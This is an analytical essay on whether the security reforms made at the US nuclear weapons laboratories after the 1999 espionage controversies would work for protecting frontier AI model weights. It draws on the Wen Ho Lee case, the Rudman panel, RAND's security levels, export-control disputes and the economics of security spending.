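# Whether the security reforms of the US nuclear weapons laboratories would work at private frontier AI developers

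## What went wrong at the weapons laboratories, and what AI developers have to protect

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear weapons at three laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. In the late 1990s, a series of espionage controversies pushed the government to change how it supervised the laboratories, how their staff handled computer disks and tapes, and how it screened staff and visitors. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now also have something to keep secret from foreign intelligence services. Whether the laboratories' reforms would help them depends partly on what went wrong at the laboratories, which is less settled than the headlines of 1999 suggested.

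### Who ran the laboratories

The laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated, which means that the government owns the site and pays for the work, while a university or company runs the laboratory under contract and employs the staff. In 1999 the University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore, Lockheed Martin ran Sandia, and the Department of Energy supervised all three. The department was an awkward fit for this role. Congress had assembled it in 1977 from more than 40 agencies and organisations in response to an energy crisis, and by 1999 nuclear weapons took about a third of its $18 billion budget. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a body of outside experts that advises the White House, counted some 34,000 contract employees in the weapons programme, about 20,800 of them at the three laboratories. Across the department, contract employees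 outnumbered federal ones by roughly nine to one.

Only authorised people may see classified information. A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that someone may see it. Nuclear weapons information is classed as Restricted Data, which US law treats as secret whoever produces it, so a university physicist who works out a warhead design has produced a state secret. Laboratory staff who need this data hold a Department of Energy Q clearance.

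### The suspected loss of warhead designs

In 1995 a US intelligence agency obtained a classified Chinese report that discussed seven American thermonuclear warheads, including the W-88, which arms the Navy's Trident submarine missiles. Some of the technical detail was still highly sensitive. Suspicion fell on the weapons laboratories. The Department of Energy's intelligence office opened an administrative inquiry, which grew into an FBI investigation.

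The document gave little reason to suspect the laboratories in particular. According to *Assessments*, a chapter of the 1999 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the same information had circulated for more than a decade among the laboratories, the rest of the Department of Energy, the Defense Department and private contractors. Many government and military bodies had had key facts about the W-88 since at least 1983. Yet the government opened only one investigation, which covered one warhead, a four-year period and one group of possible sources, the bomb designers at the laboratories. Nor had anyone established when or why the Chinese authors wrote the document, or why someone passed it to the Americans.

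The controversy peaked in May 1999, when a select committee of Congress under Representative Christopher Cox released its findings. According to the Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), the committee judged the department's security and counterintelligence (detecting and thwarting foreign spies) completely inadequate, and concluded that this had let China acquire classified information on seven types of warhead. Some people then claimed that China had learned very little and could do little with it, while others claimed that it had nearly duplicated the W-88 warhead. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rejected both views. It largely endorsed a damage assessment that the intelligence agencies had finished in April 1999 and that a separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah had reviewed.

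### The Wen Ho Lee case

Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born weapons scientist, in March 1999 on suspicion of spying for China, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Wen Ho Lee Freed in Plea Bargain* (2000). Prosecutors charged him that December with 59 counts. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2000), a member of the House listed ten counts of unlawfully obtaining defence information and ten of wilfully retaining it. The member complained that the government had, to the speaker's knowledge, taken no precautions to stop Lee from fleeing or handing over the material in the nine months between his dismissal and arrest.

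The material was computer data. *Statement of Attorney General Janet Reno* (2000) described the charge as downloading classified information about the nuclear arsenal from a secured computer. *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case* referred to nuclear design and source codes that Lee had copied and removed from Los Alamos. Such codes had grown more valuable in the 1990s because computer simulation was replacing test explosions as the way to tell whether a weapon would work.

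On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one of the 59 counts. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records his account that in 1994 he used an unsecure computer in one division of the laboratory to download a file relating to the national defence on to a tape, known in the case as Tape L. He also said he kept the tape although he knew the laboratory's rules forbade him to have it outside the perimeter of another division. The case concerned seven tapes, and prosecutors did not know what had happened to them.

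That ignorance shaped the plea bargain. The count carried up to ten years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Lee was sentenced to the 278 days he had already served, with no fine and no supervision afterwards. In exchange, he swore that he had never passed the tapes or files to anyone and had never intended to. He also agreed to explain in writing how he had disposed of the tapes, and to answer questions under oath for ten days, six hours a day. If the court later found that he had knowingly lied about the tapes, the agreement would lapse.

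ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reported that Judge James Parker then apologized to Lee for the "unfair" way the executive branch had held him, and said the top decision-makers at the Departments of Justice and Energy had "embarrassed our entire nation". Lee had spent his detention in solitary confinement. The case also added to a long dispute over racial profiling.

The conviction proves that a scientist with legitimate access copied defence information to a portable tape and kept it where he was not allowed to. It does not prove that he gave the tape to anyone, that he had any part in the loss of W-88 data, or that the W-88 data came from Los Alamos at all. For a company worried about the theft of a computer file, the copying is the more instructive part. Department inspectors had already warned in 1986, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, that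 a user at one weapons laboratory could remove a file's classification without detection and move the file from the secure part of the computer system to the open part, where any authorised user could reach it, on site or off. Thirteen years later the Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, confirmed that somebody had transferred classified weapons codes at Los Alamos to an unclassified system.

### What the Rudman panel found

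President Clinton had asked the board in March 1999 to examine security at the laboratories. Its chairman, the former senator Warren Rudman, led a panel of four that included a physicist, Sidney Drell, and a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, Ann Caracristi. In 90 days the panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses and visited five sites. The panel's members reported in mid-June that the department had the worst record on secrecy they had ever encountered.

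The panel attributed much of the trouble to the department's structure. When panel members asked senior officials to whom they were accountable, the answer was always "It depends". One laboratory, Sandia, answered to nine security organisations inside the department. Security managers did not control their own money, which was spread over many offices. Spending on safeguards and security fell by roughly a third over about a decade, and in fiscal year 1997 the department budgeted $3.7 million for counterintelligence but spent only $2.3 million. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board cited a 1998 review which found no adequate system of penalties and rewards for contractors' day-to-day security, short of cancelling a contractor's whole contract.

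Earlier reforms had not lasted. A task force under Energy Secretary James Watkins condemned the department's security in December 1990, but two years later a new administration let the task force's proposals lapse. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up another list of reforms in 1996, which was abandoned when he left. The department had nine secretaries in 22 years, and permanent officials had learned that they could defeat a reform by waiting for its sponsor to leave.

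The panel was even harsher about culture, finding attitudes that ranged from grudging accommodation to "smug disregard". Some of its examples are convincing. One laboratory gave Q clearances to more than 2,000 employees who did not need classified information. Elsewhere in the department, people obtained clearances to shorten their walk from the car park. Officials at one laboratory at first declined to fix a vulnerability because nobody had assigned a probability to the loss. The panel attributed these attitudes to researchers in an esoteric field who saw little reason to defer to administrators who did not understand their work. This is also the least well-supported part of the report, because it relies on what officials said in interviews, and the panel conceded that those officials had no agreed definition of the culture they were blaming.

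The findings on computers are more concrete. The networks were less secure than the physical sites. The fences were in good order, and the guards had, if anything, too much equipment: in 1996 the department's inspector general found that Los Alamos owned more than four weapons for each armed officer. But inspections that congressional auditors summarised in 1991 had found more than 220 weaknesses in computer systems at 16 facilities. An internal review in 1994 found users of unclassified computers still compromising classified information, and staff had sent classified material to outsiders by ordinary e-mail. New cases of secret data on open systems kept appearing even after a corrective plan of July 1998. In the spring of 1999 Richardson stopped the weapons laboratories' computer systems for several weeks. But the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote in June that a dishonest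 employee could still copy nuclear secrets to a tape and walk out with it in a pocket.

The panel was mostly careful about what all this showed, and its mandate did not extend to deciding whether particular acts of espionage had taken place. It wrote that in most cases the record supported "plausible inferences" about who had taken what, without irrefutable proof, and the damage to American security was unknown and might be unknowable. But the same report also stated that sensitive weapons information "was certainly lost to espionage". Both statements can be true, since the panel could be sure of some loss without being sure of its source or size. The panel put its evidence on specific cases in a classified appendix, so readers without access to it have to take the stronger statement on trust.

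The reforms are hard to judge by their results. Nobody knows how much the laboratories lost before 1998, so there is no baseline for measuring how much loss the later measures prevented. People could count only missing disks, staff who ignored a rule, and weeks of work that a laboratory gave up.

### The reforms

The main steps ran from a presidential directive in 1998 to the replacement of the operator at Los Alamos eight years later.

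| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 February 1998 | President Clinton signs Presidential Decision Directive 61, which orders the department to rebuild its counterintelligence programme |
| 13 November 1998 | Richardson submits a plan of 31 actions, among them lie-detector tests for staff with access to sensitive information |
| 4 March 1999 | The department sends the laboratories its plan for carrying out the directive |
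| April 1999 | Richardson halts the weapons laboratories' computer systems for several weeks and redraws the reporting lines of the department's field offices |
| May 1999 | Richardson creates a central security office and a separate oversight office, both reporting to him, and announces controls on removable media |
| October 1999 | Congress creates the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, which opens in March 2000 |
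| July 2004 | Los Alamos halts nearly all work after a report of missing classified disks and a laser accident; the department suspends the use of classified removable media at its other sites |
| June 2006 | A consortium that includes the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel takes over Los Alamos from the university |

More than a year passed between the president signing the order (the first entry) and the laboratories receiving instructions to carry it out (the third). Officials fought over whether counterintelligence should report directly to the secretary, and whether the programme should cover all the department's laboratories or only those that worked on weapons. They also fought over lie detectors, which the department accepted only after the president's National Security Advisor and the Director of Central Intelligence stepped in. Some staff refused to help,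 saying "It won't work", and White House budget officials resisted paying for the programme.

By mid-June 1999 the department said it had substantially carried out the directive, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board noted that the department still had no new policy on foreign visits and no effective lie-detector programme. The board doubted that Richardson's changes would last beyond his time in office, and proposed moving the weapons work into a new agency.

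### What model weights are

A model's weights are the thing most worth stealing from a frontier AI developer. They are a very large set of numbers, the model's internal parameters after training. Training adjusts these parameters repeatedly, using an enormous body of data, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights, suitable computers and knowledge of how the model is built can run it.

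RUSI (2026), the British defence and security institute, distinguishes open models, whose weights anyone may download, from closed models, which customers can use only through a chat product or programming interface while the weights stay with the company. Theft is a concern only for closed models, because there is no point in guarding a copy of weights that the company has already published.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target a model's weights. They hold, in one file, the results of a developer's spending on computing power, data and better methods. The report cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These prices are for models from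 2023, but the gap between them shows why weights are worth stealing, since a thief avoids nearly all the cost of developing the model.

Someone who steals a model also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this to someone who runs a private copy, and it has no way to get the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. It pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

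Developers have to protect the design of their models as well as the weights. RAND thought the design harder to protect, because engineers can carry it in their heads and many of them need to know it. The weights of a leading model already ran to terabytes in 2024, which is too much to memorise and enough for an alert defender to notice in transit, and few jobs require anyone to read or copy the whole file. But a commercial model has to be online to answer customers, so a company cannot simply keep the weights offline. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds to the list of things to protect the research and software that would let a rival build a comparable model, the inputs that an enemy could poison, and the outputs that could be used to train an imitation. It focuses mainly on a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more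 used inside the company than sold.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and AI company staff, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights, from stolen passwords and bribed employees to armed break-ins. They defined five security levels according to the kind of attacker each should stop.

- Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, including hackers who try the same attack on everyone.
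- SL2 stops most professionals who are looking for an easy target and will spend only moderate effort on any one company. It makes no provision for insiders, meaning people whose legitimate access lets them steal.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 stops most ordinary operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the sort that such bodies can mount more than 100 times a year.
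- SL5 stops most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, and each step up adds more than the last. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Thiergart and colleagues imagine an SL5 operation as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. SL3 should prevent copying like Lee's, by an employee with legitimate access. Defending against the Chinese intelligence services that worried the Cox committee would require SL4 or SL5.

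The scale summarizes expert opinion, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. RAND reported that, for the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nobody has publicly tested either view. Each level describes measures that should probably defeat certain attackers, but a company or government still has to decide which attackers matter and therefore how much security a given model needs.

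### Where developers stand in 2026

In mid-2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security agencies. The developers' own documents have tended to describe aims. In 2025 Google DeepMind recommended security at around SL2 to SL4 for its models, depending on how dangerous their abilities became. Anthropic went further that year and said it had put its own ASL-3 standard into effect. It described the standard as strong protection against most attackers who might try to steal weights.

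There is little public evidence for 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay published in or after April of that year, rates the frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3, meaning that their security is adequate against criminals and insiders but not against states. This is a single judgement about the whole industry and can't replace an inspection of each company. The essay also describes two reported breaches. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used access meant for an outside contractor to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was releasing only to selected users. Gaining access to a model is less serious than copying its weights. But SL3 should cover weaknesses like the misuse of a contractor's legitimate access, so the Anthropic breach is a reason to treat the SL3 rating as generous.

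SL5 is still a plan. Thiergart and Tzfati belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that draws on security staff from the AI companies, data-centre operators and former government officials. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft standard of March 2026 concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any private company can vet its own staff well enough for SL5, or whether the government would have to do some of the vetting.

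## How the two kinds of institution differ in law, money and the thing protected

The laboratories' reforms depended on conditions that a private company mostly lacks. Federal law already made the information secret, a single customer paid to protect it, and the designs stayed useful for decades. An AI developer has to protect a product that it sells every day, while competing with rivals that would benefit from any delay.

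| | Weapons laboratories | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the information secret | The Atomic Energy Act, from the moment the information exists | The company's own decision, backed by trade-secret law and contracts |
| Longest prison term for giving it to a foreign state | Life | 15 years, under trade-secret law |
| Government control over who has access | Security clearances | Occasional export-control orders, on disputed legal grounds |
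| Who pays for security | The government, which reimburses the operator's costs | The company, from revenue and investors' money |
| Who bears the harm of a theft | The state that pays for the protection | The company in part, and the public for the rest |
| What a slowdown costs | Time | Time, and ground lost to rivals |
| How much people use it | A limited circle of cleared staff, now and then | Constantly, to answer every customer |
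| How long it stays valuable | Decades | Months or a few years commercially, longer for misuse |
| What an outsider can learn by using it | Nothing, since no outsider uses it | Enough to train a partial imitation |

### How nuclear information becomes secret

Most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. The executive order that gives officials this power covers only information the government owns, produces or controls, so they cannot use it to classify a company's private research. For nuclear weapons, Congress wrote separate rules for Restricted Data into the Atomic Energy Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2017) explains.

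According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first, and it stays secret until the government releases it. The Act, as published on GovInfo, requires officials to keep reviewing what they could release without undue risk, and gives the Defense Department a say over data that mainly concerns the military use of weapons.

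Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who passes on Restricted Data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who passes it on with only reason to believe it will be used that way faces up to ten years. The law applies to people whether or not they hold the data lawfully, and a neighbouring section sets a maximum of life for anyone who acquires it with the same hostile intent. In October 1999 Congress raised the maximum fine from $20,000 to $100,000.

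The Act mattered to the reforms more as a source of authority than as a threat. It lets officials decide who may see the data, refuse a clearance to a contractor's employee, and prescribe the safes and networks that hold the files. Officials can have this authority over private companies too. De La Bruyère (2025), a China specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, points out that Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 to let private companies commercialise nuclear technology under federal oversight. Congress could do something similar for AI, but it has not.

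### What protects model weights

A model's weights are secret because the company chooses to keep them secret, and the law then provides penalties for stealing them. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret can bring ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. The owner can also sue. The law protects the secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it, but a company has wide discretion over what those measures are, and no official has to approve its staff or inspect its servers.

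Contracts fill some of the gaps. Employees sign confidentiality agreements and customers accept terms of use, but neither document binds a foreign intelligence service, and the company has to notice a breach before it can act on one. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quotes an indictment alleging that a Google engineer pasted data from source files into a note-taking application, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

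The government's other instrument is export control, the system of licences for sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. In January 2025, a Commerce Department rule applied it to the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a new rule formally removed the control on weights, effective 19 November 2026, and tightened the controls on chips.

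Five months earlier, on 12 June 2026, the department had issued a much broader order, requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by cutting off every customer. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, as Cybersecurity News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

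Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to issue this order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the department fairly regularly sends private letters telling an exporter that certain dealings need a licence, often over chip sales to China, but called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued. As the lawyers describe it, the order would have done little against theft, because it restricted who could have the models but set no requirements for how Anthropic stored the weights.

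Officials can pressure AI developers without a statute. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House request that Anthropic could in theory have ignored, though doing so would have worsened relations. It also quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, on "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Such pressure may delay a release, but it is a poor basis for a clearance system, which needs investigators, fixed standards and a way to appeal.

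### Could a model be "born secret"?

Some researchers think the Atomic Energy Act already applies to certain models. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson at Princeton, starts from a 1979 court case. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it explained together concepts that nobody had disclosed in combination before, and a judge issued a preliminary injunction. By this reasoning, if a chatbot's answer amounts to a workable weapon design, it may be Restricted Data even if the chatbot learned its physics from public documents, and the developer may have communicated it.

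It is harder to show that a model's weights are Restricted Data than that its answers are. If anyone can download a model and retrieve nuclear secrets from it, Zhang and Henderson suggest, the weights, or the part that encodes the secrets, might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the secrets there. If the company keeps the weights and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers would count. The Act's wording leaves room for treating the weights themselves as Restricted Data, since it covers any item "involving or incorporating" such data. Its list of items includes a "model", but in a 1954 statute that presumably means a physical mock-up. A prosecutor would also have to show that the developer had reason to believe the data would harm the United States. The judge in 1979 largely assumed this once he had found the article dangerous, and the assumption would be easier to make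 about a company that had published warnings about its own model's nuclear knowledge.

Even if a court accepted all of this, the Act would protect very little of what a thief wants. It does not cover the ability to find software flaws, which prompted the June order, or the ability to do AI research, or anything about biology. A developer could probably avoid the Act by removing weapons physics from the training data, which would leave its weights almost as valuable and no better protected than before. A developer that fell under the Act would have to keep uncleared staff away from the weights and might have to stop selling the model. The case law is also thin. The government dropped the *Progressive* case after other people published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the "born secret" doctrine. The government could credibly use the doctrine to threaten a developer over the release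 of a model that can design bombs, but not as a general basis for guarding weights.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts expect clear authorisation before an agency decides questions of such importance. They expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms but probably not weights. They read a 1990s appeals court decision on encryption software as denying protection to code that only instructs a machine, and weights look more like such code than like a research paper. That decision does not bind other courts. A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, which courts allow only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Congress might therefore be able to put a model's weights under a secrecy law, but not the methods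 used to produce them.

### Who pays, and who bears the loss

At the laboratories, the government reimburses the operator's allowable costs and also pays a fee, so a new vault or a longer background check doesn't reduce the operator's profit, and salaries continue when work is halted. An AI developer pays for all of this itself, from revenue or from investors who expect a return.

The company also has less reason to pay for security than the public would like. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's report about model weights, attributes this partly to externalities, meaning harm to people outside the decision. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in an American model for use in wartime, which does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime. Theft is similar, because the company loses part of its lead but does not pay for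 the damage when somebody uses the stolen model to attack a hospital.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a theft would cost a company $2 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $20 billion. A $300 million security measure that lowered the chance of theft by ten percentage points would reduce the company's expected losses by $200 million and society's by $2 billion. A company considering only its own interest would reject the measure, even though the benefit to society exceeds the cost.

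If the argument is right, AI developers will have too little security rather than none. Aschenbrenner notes that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Their success fits the argument, because a trading firm itself bears nearly all the loss from a leaked strategy.

The laboratories are an awkward comparison because the state bore the loss from security failures there and still cut security spending. Making the government pay removes one reason for neglect, but officials can still prefer to spend the money on things with visible results.

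### Why acting alone costs ground

Competition also discourages private developers from tightening security. Aschenbrenner imagines security measures that slow a developer's research by 10%. If every American developer adopts them, their relative positions stay the same and the country keeps its secrets. If only one does, it releases its models later and loses customers to the others. Each company does better by waiting, whatever the others do, so all of them may wait even if all would prefer the safer outcome. Nevo makes the same point, citing as evidence OpenAI's safety framework of the time, which did not commit the company to any concrete security benchmark, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

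Making a company liable for the harm, or paying part of its security bill, would deal with the externality. But only a rule that binds all its rivals would stop them from profiting from its caution. The competition argument applies only to measures that slow the work. A company can delete a spare copy of the weights, or remove access from people who never use it, without waiting for its rivals, because these steps barely slow it down. Los Alamos never had to weigh the risk of losing business to a rival, because no competitor was ready to take its customer when it halted work in 2004.

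### Secrets that last and secrets that age

Warhead designs go out of date slowly. Some of the W-88 detail in the Chinese document was still highly sensitive after more than a decade in circulation. Few people need to open such files on a given day, even if the department had been careless about whom it cleared to do so. Locking the files up therefore inconveniences some designers but interrupts little other work.

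A developer constantly uses the weights to serve customers, so it has to keep working copies on the servers that run the model. Aschenbrenner expects the computers that serve models to far outnumber those that train them, and worries that companies will protect the serving computers less well. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

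Weights also lose their commercial value faster, though it is hard to say how fast. Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview to selected users in April 2026, and by June it had Mythos 5. A rival who had stolen the April model would have been a version behind within about two months. The danger from a stolen model does not fall at the same rate. A criminal needs only a model that can find a flaw nobody has repaired, even if better models exist. Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of a model able to automate AI research, because the thief could immediately use it to build better ones, and having it for a few months might be enough. He thinks training methods keep their value longer, since developers can use them in every later model.

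Delaying a theft is therefore worth more to an AI company than it was to the laboratories. Delaying a spy by a year does little to protect a weapon design that will matter for thirty years. A year's delay in stealing model weights might remove much of their commercial value to the thief and give defenders time to fix the flaws that the model can find. So a measure that only slows copying could be well worth having at an AI developer, even though it would have been second-rate at Los Alamos.

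### Copying a model through its answers

A customer can also take something from a model without access to its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions, stores the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model has its own weights and usually its own general training, and it imitates the first model best on the kinds of question that were asked. In model extraction, the attacker chooses questions and analyses the outputs to work out some of the original parameters. Nevo lists both among the ways to attack an AI developer.

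The laboratories did not face this problem, because outsiders had no access to warheads. Fences, disk controls and background checks do not help, because the information leaves through the product, mixed in with ordinary customer use. A developer has to check who opens accounts, limit how much each customer can ask, look for patterns typical of data collection, and withhold the model's intermediate reasoning.

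Distillation also makes guarding the weights less useful. If a rival can get much of a model's commercial value by training on its answers, even perfect security for the weights protects only the rest. That security probably protects the most for abilities that the company does not sell to the public, such as writing attack software, because a rival can learn only from answers that the model gives.

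### Where the likeness holds

A handful of companies hold the most capable AI models, just as three laboratories held the weapon designs, and both groups have had to deal with Chinese intelligence services. In both cases the overseer knows less than the people it oversees. The Rudman panel found researchers who saw little reason to defer to administrators. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, the June order followed another American company's warning about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws found through the bypass were minor and could also be found by other public models. The two sides had no agreed way to settle the dispute.

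The two research cultures are partly alike. AIP's *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999), a collection of extracts, quotes the panel on the "basic tension" between government secrecy and scientific inquiry, which depends on spreading information widely. AI researchers, too, published nearly everything until a few years ago. But Sidney Drell, the physicist on the panel, told the Senate that the laboratories' scientists were there out of patriotism, and an AI company cannot assume the same of its staff. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that some people inside the companies may want to release weights on principle.

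### The case for treating AI developers like weapons programmes

Aschenbrenner took the comparison furthest. He argued that AI far beyond human ability would decide military competition, and that the developers' secrets therefore deserved the same protection as the blueprints of a nuclear submarine. He estimated that the training methods could easily be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times the computing power.

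He thought private companies could not prevent this. Russian hackers had recently stolen the e-mails of Microsoft executives, and an unnamed security expert had told him that even after a company's crash security programme, China could probably still get the weights if it made them its top priority. He argued that only the state could vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the knowledge of the National Security Agency. His proposed measures would create something close to a weapons laboratory, with data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, and cleared researchers working in rooms built for classified material. He answered the objection that this would slow research by saying it was better to build a lead at 90% of the speed than to have China steal it.

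His historical precedent supports only part of this. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements which suggested that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. A German scientist then measured graphite wrongly and had no published figure to check against, so the German project turned to heavy water, which was a serious mistake. The episode is good evidence that withholding a single result can matter. But Fermi withheld his voluntarily, under pressure from a colleague, six years before Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act, so it supports discipline among researchers better than it supports state control of them.

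Hendrycks and colleagues, who include a former chief executive of Google and the founder of Scale AI, reply that companies could not achieve security against a superpower without unacceptable sacrifices. The effort could take years, drive away many of their foreign researchers, and require everyone else to move to an isolated site. They also warn that a rival state may sabotage a fortified American project before it finishes if the project seems to be heading for a decisive advantage. They would settle for stopping well-resourced terrorists and insiders who want to publish the weights, because nobody can recall a model once it is published. These arguments are persuasive against relocating a whole workforce but weaker against measures that protect only the weights, since few jobs require anyone to copy them.

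The laboratories' history is another objection. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is imperfect, and his list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million of its security-clearance files. Clearances, guards and the threat of prison did not stop Wen Ho Lee, and officials had the authority to fix the weaknesses but took years to use it.

His description of the companies is also out of date. He rated their security about equal to an ordinary start-up's, whereas the 2026 essay on the AI security gap rates the leading ones at roughly SL3. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did. His claim that a company probably cannot withstand a top-priority state operation without government help still holds, and RAND believed it too. Nevo draws a more cautious conclusion from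 it, that the government should develop the tools for SL5 now and leave open whether anyone has to use them. This avoids slowing research today, but tools that nobody has tried under working conditions may perform poorly in an emergency.

### Four questions for each reform

Some of the laboratories' reforms depended on state power and public money much more than others did, so the same questions need to be answered separately for each reform.

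- What authority did it use? A company can replace some government powers with an employment contract or a decision by its managers. It cannot give itself access to intelligence files or the power to imprison.
- Who paid? A measure that the government reimbursed at Los Alamos may be cheap enough for a company to adopt anyway, or may need public money or a rule that binds its rivals too.
- Did it reduce risk at the laboratories? Without a baseline, the evidence is mostly indirect. A measure that failed where the state had every advantage needs a good explanation before a company copies it.
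- Does it act on a way that someone would actually steal weights? A rule written for disks in a safe may do nothing about a file that thousands of servers are reading.

A reform transfers to a private developer if what made it work at the laboratories would also work there. Congress can supply missing legal authority, and a subsidy or a rule that applies to all developers can deal with the cost, though both take time. Neither will make a measure effective if it does not affect how a thief would get the model weights.

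## Reorganising oversight and penalising the operator

Congress responded to the controversies of 1999 mainly by creating a new agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), to take over direction of the laboratories, so that one official would answer for the security of the weapons work. A few years later the government penalised the University of California, which ran Los Alamos, by cutting its fee and opening its contract to competitors. Both reforms were based on the assumption that people guard secrets better when a superior can identify and penalise those who fail to.

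### Too many overseers

Rudman's panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board traced the chain of command above Sandia in *Reorganization*, a chapter of its 1999 report. The laboratory dealt first with a local federal office of about 55 people, which answered to a field office in Albuquerque with about 1,300. At headquarters, different programme offices supervised different parts of Sandia's contract. The department had 11 field offices with about 6,000 staff in total, and 18 committees of Congress oversaw its work. Laboratory officials told the panel that they received confusing and often contradictory instructions.

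The panel preferred the methods of the National Reconnaissance Office, the Defense Department agency that buys and runs spy satellites. It managed more than 1,000 contracts with about 250 contract officers, and kept only one or two people at each of its largest contractors. This comparison is a little unfair, since it sets one agency's contract officers against another's entire field staff. The panel's account of how the satellite agency handled security is more useful:

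- The security chief set policy and checked that people followed it, but the managers who ran each programme were responsible for carrying it out.
- A security official took part in decisions at every level, with a vote equal to a programme manager's.
- Security staff put their requirements into a satellite's plan and budget at the start.
- A contractor that fell short could lose its performance fee.

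The panel based its high opinion of this system largely on what a senior CIA official had told it, and gave no count of leaks or thefts.

### Rudman's two options and Richardson's objections

The panel proposed taking the weapons work out of the department's ordinary structure in one of two ways. Congress could create a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, whose director would report only to the secretary, or a fully independent agency like NASA, whose head would report to the president. Either agency would have its own lawyers, inspector general, personnel office, budget line and security chief, and only Congress could change its mission. The panel expressed no preference in its written report. At a hearing a week later, Rudman favoured the semi-autonomous agency because, as AIP reported, a fully separate one might have cut the weapons laboratories off from the department's other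 science.

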